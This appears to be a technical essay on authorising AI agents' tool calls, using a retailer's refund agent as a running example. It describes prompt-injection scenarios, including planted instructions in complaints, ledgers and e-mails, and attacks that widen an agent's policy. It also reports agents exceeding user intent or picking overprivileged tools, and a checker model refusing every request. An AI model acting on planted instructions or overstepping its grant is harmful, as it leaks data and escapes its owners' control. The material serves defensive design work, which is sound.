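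Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, adds a way to revise the policy during the task. A model writes the initial rules from the user's request, and may propose changes after a tool returns new information. A solver then tests whether the new policy P′ allows any call that the old policy P did not:

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)    apply the change automatically
otherwise       ask for approval
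```

A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. Suppose the agent reads a to-do list with an instruction to post a summary to the user's Slack account. Adding the Slack tool widens the policy, so it needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, restricting messages to that name narrows the policy and takes effect immediately. If a planted instruction leads the model to add a tool for sending e-mail, the solver identifies the expansion even though the model did not detect the attack.

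These sources work best together. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines fixed limits for each role, a classifier that reads the task, and a list of forbidden combinations. If the classifier makes a mistake, the role's limits still apply. For the refund agent, a template should be enough, and a model could at most remove permissions a particular case doesn't need.

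### What the tests found

| System | Model | Protection | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another | Task success stayed about the same |
| Conseca | Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024 | Blocked one planted instruction in every task where following it was inappropriate | Tasks completed fell from 14.0 to 12.0 out of 20 |
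| MiniScope | None in the solver | Models given the solver's job reached 70–83% optimality if proprietary and 20–34% if open | At most 7% more delay; simulated Gmail users had to confirm 18–60% of the time |
| El Helou and colleagues | GPT-4o | 7% of accepted requests were wrong in one-tool tasks, and 19% in three-tool tasks | The matcher accepted 99% of valid requests in one-tool tasks, 82% in two-tool tasks and 57% in three-tool tasks |

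These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are about two years old. Newer models may write better grants and may resist more attacks without any grant. With Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, only 6.8% of the attacks in Progent's main benchmark succeeded without protection, and 0.5% succeeded with it.

Progent's results suggest that the policy written before the task provides most of the protection. This initial policy alone cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. Further updates lowered it to 1.0%, even though Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed expansion to imitate a careless user. They also report that agents completed more tasks with these updates than with the fixed initial policy. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded, but the test assumed a reviewer who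 knew what to reject. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

In the main benchmark, however, Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. The refund agent's grant must also restrict reading, so a retailer can't assume that task success would hold up as well.

The agent failed some tasks under Conseca because the policy was too narrow. It sometimes refused harmless steps that the task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary, and the simple test agent then got stuck. The agent completed hardly more tasks (12.2) under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion. The attack test used a single e-mail telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities, so it provides little evidence about other attacks.

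In El Helou and colleagues' tests, errors accumulated because an agent needed all its tools to finish a task. When they combined the decisions for each three-tool task, the false-denial rate reached 78%. The matcher did better on a public dataset whose tasks named the required steps more explicitly, accepting 86% of valid requests in three-tool tasks. Even a model that accepted 99% of valid requests would leave about 10% of ten-tool tasks without a needed tool, assuming independent errors. The study tested only the matcher, so it doesn't show how often an agent could have finished the task another way.

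MiniScope measured the size of the permission set, the added delay and the user's effort, but not the share of tasks completed. In its example of an attack, an e-mail about an event contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent's new plan therefore needs permission to delete, the user refuses, and the task stops. This prevents the deletion, but it also prevents the user's reply from being sent.

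### Permissions that shrink during the task

A fixed grant permits the same operations throughout a task, although some become more dangerous once the agent has read confidential data. The Agent Access Model deals with this by removing permissions during the task.

At the start, the system calculates the intersection and issues a credential for this agent, person and task. The credential expires no later than the task does. Before each action, the harness freezes the complete request so that it executes exactly what the system checked against the grant. Renewing the credential doesn't extend the task's maximum duration or restore permissions the system has removed.

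The operator also decides in advance which events will remove permissions and which permissions each event will remove. Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet. If a response contains protected data, the harness withholds it from the model until every component that enforces the grant has switched to the reduced permissions and confirmed the change.

In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's settlement report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary for the finance team. Its ten-minute grant permits it to fetch the report, read the two ledgers, contact the processor's support service and post the summary. The run goes like this:

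1. The agent requests the report. The harness receives it, recognises it as protected and holds it back.
2. The system removes access to the processor and its support service. The agent keeps the two ledger reads and the summary, and the harness releases the report to the model.
3. The agent reads the ledgers. A memo in one of them contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case.
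4. The agent tries to open the support case, and the harness refuses. If the agent tries to connect to the processor directly, the network refuses that as well.

The original grant permitted contact with support, and the agent, task and credential are all still valid, but the request fails because the agent now has data it could leak. The agent can't leak the account history through the summary either, because the summary has fixed fields for status and totals and no free text.

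In the example, this protection can also block a useful message. The agent would probably discover a problem worth reporting to support only after comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it can't contact support. Someone has to start a new task, which begins with the same restrictions unless an authorised step establishes that the data it receives are less sensitive. Silverlock accepts that broad rules will block harmless actions too, and suggests using those refusals to improve the template.

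The Agent Access Model is a reference architecture. It describes the parts and what each must guarantee, but leaves the implementation open. Silverlock reports no measurements of attacks stopped or tasks lost, so the case for the model rests on its reasoning. That reasoning is strongest for agents that read sensitive data and have few legitimate places to send anything.

### How grants fail

A template that is too broad causes no errors, so nobody complains. Signs of one are permissions that no successful run has used, or limits far above normal use, such as a 200-euro limit when almost all refunds are under 80 euros. If a template is too narrow, tasks fail shortly after permission requests are refused, and employees finish the cases by hand. Employees may also start choosing a broader template than the case needs, which stops the refusals but leaves the narrow template uncorrected.

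Permitted calls can also do harm when combined. Suppose the template for refund cases included the address-lookup tool, which runs on another company's servers. Reading a payment record and looking up an address are both reasonable, but the agent could put payment data into the address query. *Bounded Agents* would list the two actions as a forbidden combination. This works only if the system classifies actions finely enough. If address lookups and delivery lookups both count as "lookup", the retailer can't forbid one without the other. Tsai and Bagdasarian, whose system checks actions one at a time, give the example of an agent that floods inboxes with individually harmless e-mails. The log marks every such call as allowed, so an investigator has to search the whole run for reads of protected data followed by outgoing data, or for an unusually large number of small operations.

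Some plans need more access than the task does. MiniScope can calculate the smallest set of permissions for a plan that sends records to an outside service, but that set still includes unnecessary access if the agent could have done the work locally. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look first for a good enough plan within its current grant, and to propose a wider grant or a reduced result only if there isn't one. The system could initially allow just enough read access to compare plans.

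Agents do not reliably choose the less intrusive option on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30% of the time. An organisation can detect this by comparing runs of the same kind of task. If most runs finish without a certain permission, the plans that need it are worth reviewing.

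The agent may also read text that would redefine the task. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that settles a choice within the grant from information that would widen the grant. If the grant permits sending a report to a partner's contact person, the agent can use a trusted directory to find out that the contact is Alice. But an instruction in a document to copy in Bob doesn't permit the agent to send him the report. Accepting only "yes" or "no" from a document doesn't solve the problem, because a "yes" to "is this approved for release?" still has to come from someone with the authority to approve it.

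One defence is to set an agent's permissions before it reads anything untrusted. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents. A model predicts which permissions the task will need before it can see any text from the code repository or any tool output. The host program checks the prediction and uses it to set a limit for the whole task. Sub-agents receive permissions within that limit, and the agent that delegates a subtask proposes which permissions its sub-agent should get. Training may improve these proposals. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) presents a case in which three sub-agents examined satellite images, survey data and a legal boundary definition. A trained model gave each sub-agent fewer tools and files than the untrained model did, and they still completed the task.

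This defence doesn't fully fit the refund agent, because Progent and Conseca both trust the user's request, while case 881 begins with a customer's complaint. If a model wrote the grant from the case text, the customer could influence the agent's permissions. The retailer should take the order number from a separate field, check that the order belongs to that customer, and keep the complaint away from whatever creates the grant. A request for an order, recipient or address that appears only in text the agent has read is a warning sign.

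Allowing updates during the task brings the risk back. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because malicious text in a tool's result could lead the model to relax the policy. Progent's solver now detects such changes, but this protects the user only if the approver refuses them. Shi and colleagues attacked the update step while automatically approving every change, and the attacks' success rate rose only slightly.

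### Reviewing grants from logs

Templates need correcting after real use, and Silverlock describes a review that does this. The system searches the logs for permissions that many successful runs left unused and for refusals that keep occurring in failed runs. It then proposes a narrower or wider template and attaches the evidence. A person responsible for the policy decides whether to adopt the change, which applies only to future tasks, so an agent can't gain permissions during its current run by triggering many refusals.

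For the review to work, the log has to come from the components that enforce the grant, because an attacker who can influence the model can also influence what it reports about its own actions. Each entry should identify the task, its template and the person behind it, and record what the agent requested, whether the request would have read or changed data, and what the system decided.

Suppose the refund agent's log contains 400 refusals in one month, all for attempts to read an order other than the one in the case. In 380 of them, the complaint contained the same hidden sentence, and the agent completed the proper refund anyway. The other 20 were exchanges in which the replacement item had its own order number, and an employee had to finish each case by hand. If the retailer widened the agent's grant because of the number of refusals, the attacker would have obtained the wider grant by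 repeating the attack.

The 20 exchanges are better evidence, because the refusals stopped legitimate work. Silverlock would widen a template only if the task definition and the resource owner also support the request. Here the retailer could add access to the replacement order linked to the case, which solves the problem without opening the customer's other orders.

Removing unused permissions requires similar care, because some are needed only for rare problems. An agent that reads delivery records only when a parcel goes missing may not read any in a quiet month. Before removing a permission, the reviewer should find out why it is in the template and check the logs from a busy period such as Christmas.

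## Judging requests that written rules do not settle

A task grant covers only what its author foresaw, and a request such as "get everything ready for Thursday's client meeting" fits no template. Even a precise grant can permit a request that looks wrong in context, such as a refund for a parcel reported missing that the customer signed for an hour ago. In these cases the checker has to weigh the circumstances, and it can do so by using a model, predicting the answer from people's earlier decisions, or asking a person.

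### Google's Beyond Zero

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes how Google wants to extend BeyondCorp from whole applications to single actions on single resources. Fixed rules form a "floor" that applies to every request, and further checks depend on the request's risk. Google keeps the fixed rules because a fully dynamic system would be hard to verify.

Much of the judging happens before any request arrives, when AI models turn records from personnel, identity and project systems into facts that a program can look up quickly. These facts include each person's or agent's role and team, who controls each agent, how confidential each document is, and what work people are doing. For example, a fact might be that an employee currently needs data only on customers A, B and C.

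When a request arrives, a fast evaluation compares these facts with policy. A slower one examines longer stretches of activity and can detect, for instance, that someone has opened 500% more files than their colleagues. Its findings become facts for later fast evaluations. In one of the paper's scenarios, an administrator looks up basic information that any experienced colleague would know about a system, and the permission system records this as a sign of risk. When a burst of high-risk operations follows, the fast evaluation blocks them until the administrator touches a physical security key.

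The verdict is allow, deny or challenge. A challenge requires more evidence, such as a written reason, a selfie or a manager's approval. If suspicion is stronger, the system can impose a "containment", which withdraws some or all of a person's access, sometimes until the security team has interviewed them.

The paper's main example is an internal agent called SalesGenie, which may read sales reports:

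1. SalesGenie tries to query a highly sensitive planning document in Google Drive.
2. Under BeyondCorp, the request passes. The agent and the employee who prompted it both have valid certificates and permission to read sales reports.
3. Beyond Zero looks up the employee, who works only on financial services accounts in one region and has recently tried to open other material unrelated to that work. It also looks up the document, which has the highest confidentiality level and which normally only the strategy and finance teams open.
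4. A policy requires a matching work assignment for data at that level. The employee has none, so the system issues two challenges. The employee must confirm that they intended the agent's request, then get approval from the team that owns the document.
5. The slower evaluation examines the employee's recent activity and may find an attempt to take data out of the company. In the example, the employee fails the challenges and the system contains them.

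The first challenge can expose an agent that has strayed from its task or followed a planted instruction. A dishonest employee would confirm the request, so the second challenge goes to someone else.

A fixed rule decides most of this case, after the models have classified the plan and worked out the employee's assignment. If they had labelled the plan as ordinary sales material, the rule would not have applied, and SalesGenie might have read it.

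Valente and Zalewski give no error rates, response times or test set, so it is unclear how often the models mislabel a document or how many honest employees face a challenge. Adkins and Ramamoorthy reported in *Going Beyond Zero* (July 2026) that early deployments inside Google had improved the detection of access abuse, but they gave no figures and promised implementation data in later papers.

### Predicting what a user would permit

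A personal assistant's access often depends on its user's preferences, which a system can try to learn. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an assistant could share with which tools in invented situations. They had OpenAI's o3-mini predict each person's answers from that person's earlier decisions and background, such as age group and attitude to privacy. A second program added suggestions based on people who had answered similarly.

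The test set contained 7,563 decisions by 181 people. The system wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused (false allows) and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they had allowed (false denials). Its overall accuracy was 85.1%, but approving every request would already have given 69%, because people allowed that share of them. Without any of a person's earlier decisions, the system was right only 66.9% of the time. The test included only "always share" and "never share" answers and left out less definite ones.

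The system was more accurate when it could abstain. It reached 94.4% accuracy on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, but this left the user to decide about three quarters of requests. It was weakest on some of the most sensitive data. For payment details, it refused 87.5% of the requests people would have allowed.

A support employee may be happy to share payment records with any tool, so predicting the employee's consent doesn't show that the refund agent needs those records for case 881. Prediction makes more sense when the data belong to the user, because the user's wishes then largely determine whether the agent should have access.

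*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six permission assistants, each involving the user in a different way, across three scenarios. In the system, as Zhou and Zhang describe it, persistent rules come first, and any call they don't approve goes to the assistant, which can consult the user. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from AI could make decisions less tiring, but no design was best everywhere. Three kinds of simulated user supplied the answers, so the results are more useful for comparing designs than for estimating how often real people would make mistakes.

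### Classifiers that approve coding agents' actions

The best error measurements come from coding agents, which run so many commands that their users tire of approving them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a classifier model that approves actions in place of the user of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Fixed rules first allow read-only tools and edits to files inside the project. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

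The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reconsiders only the blocked actions and reasons before it answers. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the second stage cut false denials from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of bad actions allowed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

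In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve something it shouldn't, and the tool results, which might contain planted instructions. As a result, if an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whose job that is.

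Tests with ambiguous instructions produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 software operations tasks with a clear goal but an unclear scope. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones. These results don't contradict Anthropic's figures, because the tasks were chosen to make the limits hard to infer. The 81.0% also includes harmful actions that never reached the classifier, but the classifier still allowed 70.3% of those that did.

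*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) investigates why such checks fail. It tested newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks. The three checkers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions. They blocked legitimate actions about as often as out-of-scope ones, so the test gave no significant evidence that they could distinguish the two.

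Stronger models didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code missed 1 of 24 out-of-scope actions instead of 10, but the model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false denials rose from 23 to 134.

The main problem was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the permitted scope, such as "only artifacts in the development environment that belong to Alex and the login project", false allows fell to between 8% and 26%, and false denials to 2% or 3%. The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with these statements.

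| Judge | Test set | False allows | False denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 7,563 data-sharing decisions | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real excesses, 1,000 synthetic leaks, 10,000 real calls | 17% of excesses, 5.7% of leaks | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues | 253 actions in ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 143 out-of-scope and 217 authorised actions | 54–93% | 10–37% |
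| Yang and colleagues, scope stated | The same recorded actions | 8–26% | 2–3% |

The scope sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were always complete and correct. A company's rules won't always be, so the last row is closer to a best case than to what a company should expect.

Yang and colleagues ran a common checking procedure with nine models and found that adding a sentence stating the scope cut false allows from 58% to 9%. Letting the checker also read tool results cut them to 2%, but reading tool results made no improvement without the scope sentence. Attackers also plant instructions in tool results. A company can avoid much of this problem by having the checker look up facts, such as who placed an order, in the company's own systems.

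Anthropic has since strengthened its classifier. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that the miss rate on synthetic attacks built by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Later that month, a researcher named Rehberger reported an attack that succeeded 60% to 80% of the time in a handful of runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

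### Rare violations and false alarms

Even an accurate judge raises mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 800,000 requests a day, of which 80 are off-task. If the judge catches 90% of off-task requests and wrongly stops 0.5% of good ones, close to the false-denial rate Anthropic measured on real traffic, it stops 72 off-task requests and about 4,000 good ones each day.

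| | The judge sees every request | Written rules settle all but 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Off-task requests caught | 72 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Good requests wrongly stopped | About 4,000 | About 200 |
| Share of stops that are correct | 1 in 57 | About 1 in 4 |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns. Written rules prevent most of the false alarms by settling 760,000 ordinary requests, some of which the judge would have wrongly flagged.

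The second column assumes that all 80 off-task requests reach the judge. If a carelessly written rule allows 30 of them, the judge can catch at most 50. The requests that rules can't settle are also likely to be harder, so the judge may make more mistakes on them. Even if it wrongly stopped 5% of them, it would stop about 2,000 good requests, half as many as in the first column.

A long task is more likely to finish if fewer of its requests go to the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly denies about 0.5% of requests and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrongful denial is 63% if it sees all 200 requests in a run, and about 5% if it sees only ten. A false denial is less harmful if the agent can recover. Claude Code tells the agent why a request was blocked so that it can try a safer route, and stops to ask the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

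Valente and Zalewski want Beyond Zero to handle thousands of decisions a second. At 1,000 a second, a system that needlessly challenged 0.1% of requests would do so about 86,000 times a day. Without Google's error rates, nobody outside the company can tell whether its system stays well below 0.1%.

### Reasoning or fixed limits

Google and Cloudflare both want to check each action instead of trusting an agent for a whole session. Google uses a reasoning engine for each decision, while Cloudflare's Agent Access Model keeps the agent's permissions so small that there is less to judge.

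Silverlock objects to relying on inferred intent because an attacker can influence it. Text that misleads the agent may also mislead a model inferring what the agent or user meant. In his words, "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." A fixed limit is also easier to test. The retailer can check the refund agent's 60-euro limit on case 881 by trying to pay 61 euros, but no number of trials will show that a model can never be persuaded.

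Google argues for using a judge because written rules leave too much out. A large company has millions of documents, and its employees change projects faster than anyone can rewrite their permissions. Fixed limits also don't detect misuse that stays within them. If a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, the task grant permits the refund because the order and amount are correct. A judge that can look up the delivery record might find the customer's signature.

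The two approaches overlap, since Beyond Zero also has fixed rules and most of its fast decisions apply written policy to facts prepared in advance. Silverlock says they fit together, with the Agent Access Model limiting what Google's engine has to judge. The results from Yang and colleagues support setting limits first and leaving the rest to judgment. In their tests, stating the limits helped far more consistently than using a stronger model, and it made the judges better at the decisions still left to them.

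To combine the two safely, a company has to restrict what the judge can do. OpenAI advises companies not to let untrusted content authorise consequential actions by itself. For the retailer, this could mean:

- A request outside the task grant fails, and no judge considers it.
- A routine request inside the grant passes, such as reading the payment record for order 4471.
- A request inside the grant that meets a condition for closer scrutiny, such as a refund for a missing parcel, goes to the judge. The judge can allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person, but can't add anything to the grant.

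If an attacker deceives this judge, the worst result is an action that the grant already permitted.

Beyond Zero may not always follow this principle. Valente and Zalewski suggest that a mature system could skip a security-key check when someone works at their usual time and place. This would save honest employees some effort, but it would also let an attacker avoid the check by imitating an employee's habits.

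The judge should also block any action that it finds nobody authorised, even if the risk is low. Codex's checker rates both authorisation and risk. In one test by Yang and colleagues, where the scope was stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, then approved 16 of them. Its reasons usually included that the action was small or reversible.

### When a person should decide

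A person is worth interrupting when they know something the system can't look up and a mistake would be hard to undo. Brigham and colleagues give the example of an e-mail asking an assistant to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user knows which.

The prompt also has to go to someone with the authority to approve the request. A support employee can confirm what they asked the refund agent to do, but they can't release another team's confidential data. If a written rule already forbids the request, nobody should receive a prompt, because it would let a busy employee override the rule with one click.

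People are poor at reviewing every step. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, but most of those actions were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of poor review. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

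The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was making automatic approval the default. Still, the decline during a session is what one would expect from fatigue. Adding these reviewers to the classifier would have helped very little, because they caught only six commands that it missed.

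However, fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action, another had a model review actions for them, and a third wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

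The standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than individual approval, and 14.5 points less than the model. Of the three options, "allow", "ask" and "never", participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since this group saw fewer prompts than the people who decided on each action individually. Participants may not have recognised that an action went beyond the request.

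A company should therefore write the firm prohibitions itself and save people's attention for a few real choices. In the base-rate example, if the judge refers every request it stops to a reviewer, the reviewer in the first column finds one bad request in 57 and will soon learn to click "allow". In the second column, about one in four is bad, which gives the reviewer a reason to keep reading.

Asking people to approve larger units of work may also help. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of those rejections were surely about the plan's quality, not safety, but they suggest that people do read plans. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

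### What an approval prompt must state

Silverlock requires every approval to name a fixed resource, scope and lifetime. Suppose the retailer lets the refund agent handle claims for damaged goods but wants a person to approve each payment. A bad prompt would be "refund-agent wants to use issue_refund. Allow?" The employee can't tell from this which order it concerns, how much the agent will pay or whether the approval also covers the next refund. A better prompt would contain:

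| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Resource | Order 5120, a coffee machine, case 912 |
| Scope | One refund of 180 euros to the card used for the purchase |
| Duration | This payment only; the approval expires in 15 minutes |
| Reason for asking | Damage claim without a photo |
| Effect | The retailer can't recall the payment after 18:00 |

The first three rows set the limits of the approval, and the other two help the employee decide. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found, through interviews and a survey, that software practitioners also care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

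The harness should fill in the prompt from the exact request it will execute. If the agent wrote the description, a planted instruction could lead it to describe a harmful request as routine. Any text from the customer needs a label, such as "the customer states that the machine arrived broken", so that the employee doesn't mistake a claim for a finding.

An "always allow" button lets a user turn one decision into a permanent rule, often without much thought. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. Yan notes that tests of Janus also showed that a rule based on one decision may not suit the next case. If employees keep approving the same kind of refund, the retailer should change the template through a proper review.

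People also need a way to withdraw an approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had granted. Most of the five commercial agents it examined did. If the employee approves the 180-euro refund at 14:00 and the customer sends a photo of a different machine at 15:00, the employee should be able to cancel the refund before the payment service sends it at 18:00.

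## Making and enforcing the decision

The checks on identity, registration, deployment and need each produce a result, but the payment service can only pay a refund or not pay it. The retailer therefore needs one component to combine the results into a decision and another to enforce it.

The policy enforcement point holds each request, then allows or blocks it based on the verdict from the policy decision point. The policy decision point reaches that verdict by comparing the request with policy, using sources such as the agent registry, the deployment record, the task grant and the retailer's order system. Because the two points are separate, the retailer can change a rule in one place instead of in every tool.

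### The refund request, step by step

Suppose the enforcement point is a gateway in front of the payment service. The task grant for case 881 was issued at 9:35, and the model calls the refund tool at 9:40.

1. The harness turns the call into a complete request: refund 60 euros on order 4471 to the card used for the purchase, with a unique identifier so that a retry can't pay twice. The gateway freezes this version and computes its hash.
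2. The gateway verifies the access token and the DPoP proof, which identify the refund agent and employee 27.
3. The gateway sends a query to the decision point, which looks up the agent in the registry. The entry is active, within its dates and valid for refund cases.
4. The decision point compares evidence about the running copy with the deployment record for version 14. They match.
5. The decision point compares the request with the task grant. The order is the right one and the agent hasn't spent any of the 60 euros, so the system reserves that amount.
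6. The customer reports a missing parcel, which the retailer has marked for closer scrutiny. The decision point refers the request to a judge model, which finds no delivery signature and allows the refund.
7. The gateway confirms that the hash is unchanged and passes exactly that request to the payment service.
8. The gateway logs the request, the verdict and the outcome.

The payment service still has to check at 18:00 that nobody has refunded the order in the meantime.

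Even if the text of a request is frozen, what it refers to can change. "Refund the customer's latest order" would refer to a different order if the customer bought something else during the checks. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that finds the actual object before the decision, then confirms at the time of use that the operation reaches the same object. In another system, SUDP, a custodian holds the service's credentials, validates the user's approval and carries out the matching operation itself, so the agent never receives a credential it could use for something else.

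### The query and the answer

The gateway and the decision point may come from different suppliers, so they need a common format. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group completed one in January 2026. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a query with a subject, an action, a resource and an optional context. For the refund, it might be:

```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "employee-27@retailer.example" },
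  "action": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "properties": { "amount_cents": 6000, "currency": "EUR" }
  },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "4471" },
  "context": {
    "agent": "spiffe://retailer.example/refund-agent",
    "session": "s-20417",
    "case": "881",
    "request_hash": "9f2c..."
  }
}
```

The answer could be:

```json
{
  "decision": true,
  "context": { "evaluation_id": "eval-20931", "request_hash": "9f2c..." }
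}
```

The only required field in the answer is "decision", which must be true or false. The retailer chose to add the others. Returning the hash lets the gateway confirm that the answer belongs to this request. The decision point can also sign its answer, which helps when a proxy sits between it and the gateway, because ordinary encryption protects only one connection at a time.

The decision point must rely on the gateway to describe the request correctly. Gazitt and colleagues accept this because the gateway enforces the verdict anyway. They also note that many decision points store no data and need the enforcement point to supply every attribute. For agents, it is safer for the gateway to send only identifiers and the decision point to look up the rest, since a gateway with old data could describe a retired agent as active.

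Someone also has to specify how to turn a tool call into a query. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes adding a mapping to each tool's definition. In its example, the employee and the agent come from the access token, while the customer number and case number come from the tool call's arguments. But the model writes those arguments, so a planted instruction could lead it to name another case with a more generous grant. The retailer should take the case number from its own record of the session. Because the tool server supplies the mapping, the retailer should also include the mapping in the hash of the tool definition.

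In *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) announced newer drafts in July with default mappings for tools that don't have their own. Their example marks the agent's identifier as optional, but a policy for agents should refuse any query without one.

### Referring a request without allowing it

AuthZEN decisions are either true or false, so *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) treats a referral to an approver as a special kind of denial. The decision point returns false with details of how to request approval. The enforcement point submits that request and receives a handle, which it can use to check for a result minutes or days later, even after a restart. Once someone approves, the enforcement point must send a new query, and only a true answer to that query permits the action.

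If the sponsor suspends the agent at 13:55 and at 14:00 an employee approves the 180-euro refund for the coffee machine in case 912, the new query fails, as it should. The draft also requires proof that the approval request matches the denied one, so nobody can obtain approval for one order and use it for another. If the approval form requires information that the software doesn't have, the software must not make it up. This rule is particularly useful when a model fills in the form.

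Slow approvals can outlast short task grants. If a manager answers the next morning, a ten-minute grant will already have expired, and the new query will fail even if the manager approved it. The retailer can give such cases a longer grant or start a new task after approval. Extending the old grant automatically would defeat the purpose of its time limit.

The working group adopted McGuinness's profile and the tool mapping as official drafts in June, according to the OpenID Foundation (2026). Neither is a finished standard.

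### The order of the checks

The complete rule is short:

```
allow = authenticated
        AND registered and active
        AND running an approved deployment
        AND within the task grant
        AND (settled by written rules OR allowed after referral)
```

Authentication comes first because the registry lookup needs a proven identifier. This order also makes it harder for strangers to work out the policy by sending thousands of requests and comparing the answers. The registry lookup comes next because it is quick, and if the agent is retired, its deployment and task don't need to be examined. The judge comes last because it is slow and easier to deceive than a fixed rule.

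A request has to pass every check, so the order of the checks affects only the speed and the error message unless the records change partway through. Records can change during a referral, so the decision point should repeat the earlier checks afterwards.

A retailer has to refuse a request if the agent has been retired, the program is mismatched, or the order is outside the grant. If it instead added up scores and allowed any request with a high enough total, excellent deployment evidence could outweigh the fact that the agent was retired last week.

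The system should also deny any request the policy doesn't mention. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for denial by default in 1975 because it makes mistakes easier to notice. An employee who can't look up a delivery because someone forgot to permit it will complain the same day, but if the system allows requests by default and someone forgets to forbid refunds to a new card, the mistake goes unnoticed until a thief finds it.

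AuthZEN lets the gateway send several queries together, for example one each for existence, deployment and need. With the setting "deny_on_first_deny", evaluation stops at the first refusal. The setting "permit_on_first_permit" would be unsafe here, because an active registry entry alone would be enough to end the evaluation with a "true". By default, the decision point returns every answer, and the gateway must check that all are true.

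### When a source doesn't respond

Tulshibagwale and Olivier's February draft forbids running a tool if the enforcement point can't reach the decision point or gets an invalid answer. It gives this failure a different error code from a denial. The harness has to distinguish the two because it should wait during an outage but end the attempt or make a referral after a denial. An agent that mistakes an outage for a denial may look for another way to get the data.

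Sometimes the decision point works but one of its sources is down. Refusing everything would then stop harmless work, such as finding out whether a parcel has arrived. A request can reasonably proceed on recent data if the last answer was favourable and a wrong decision would do little harm:

| Unreachable source | Reading a delivery record | Reading a payment record or issuing a refund |
|---|---|---|
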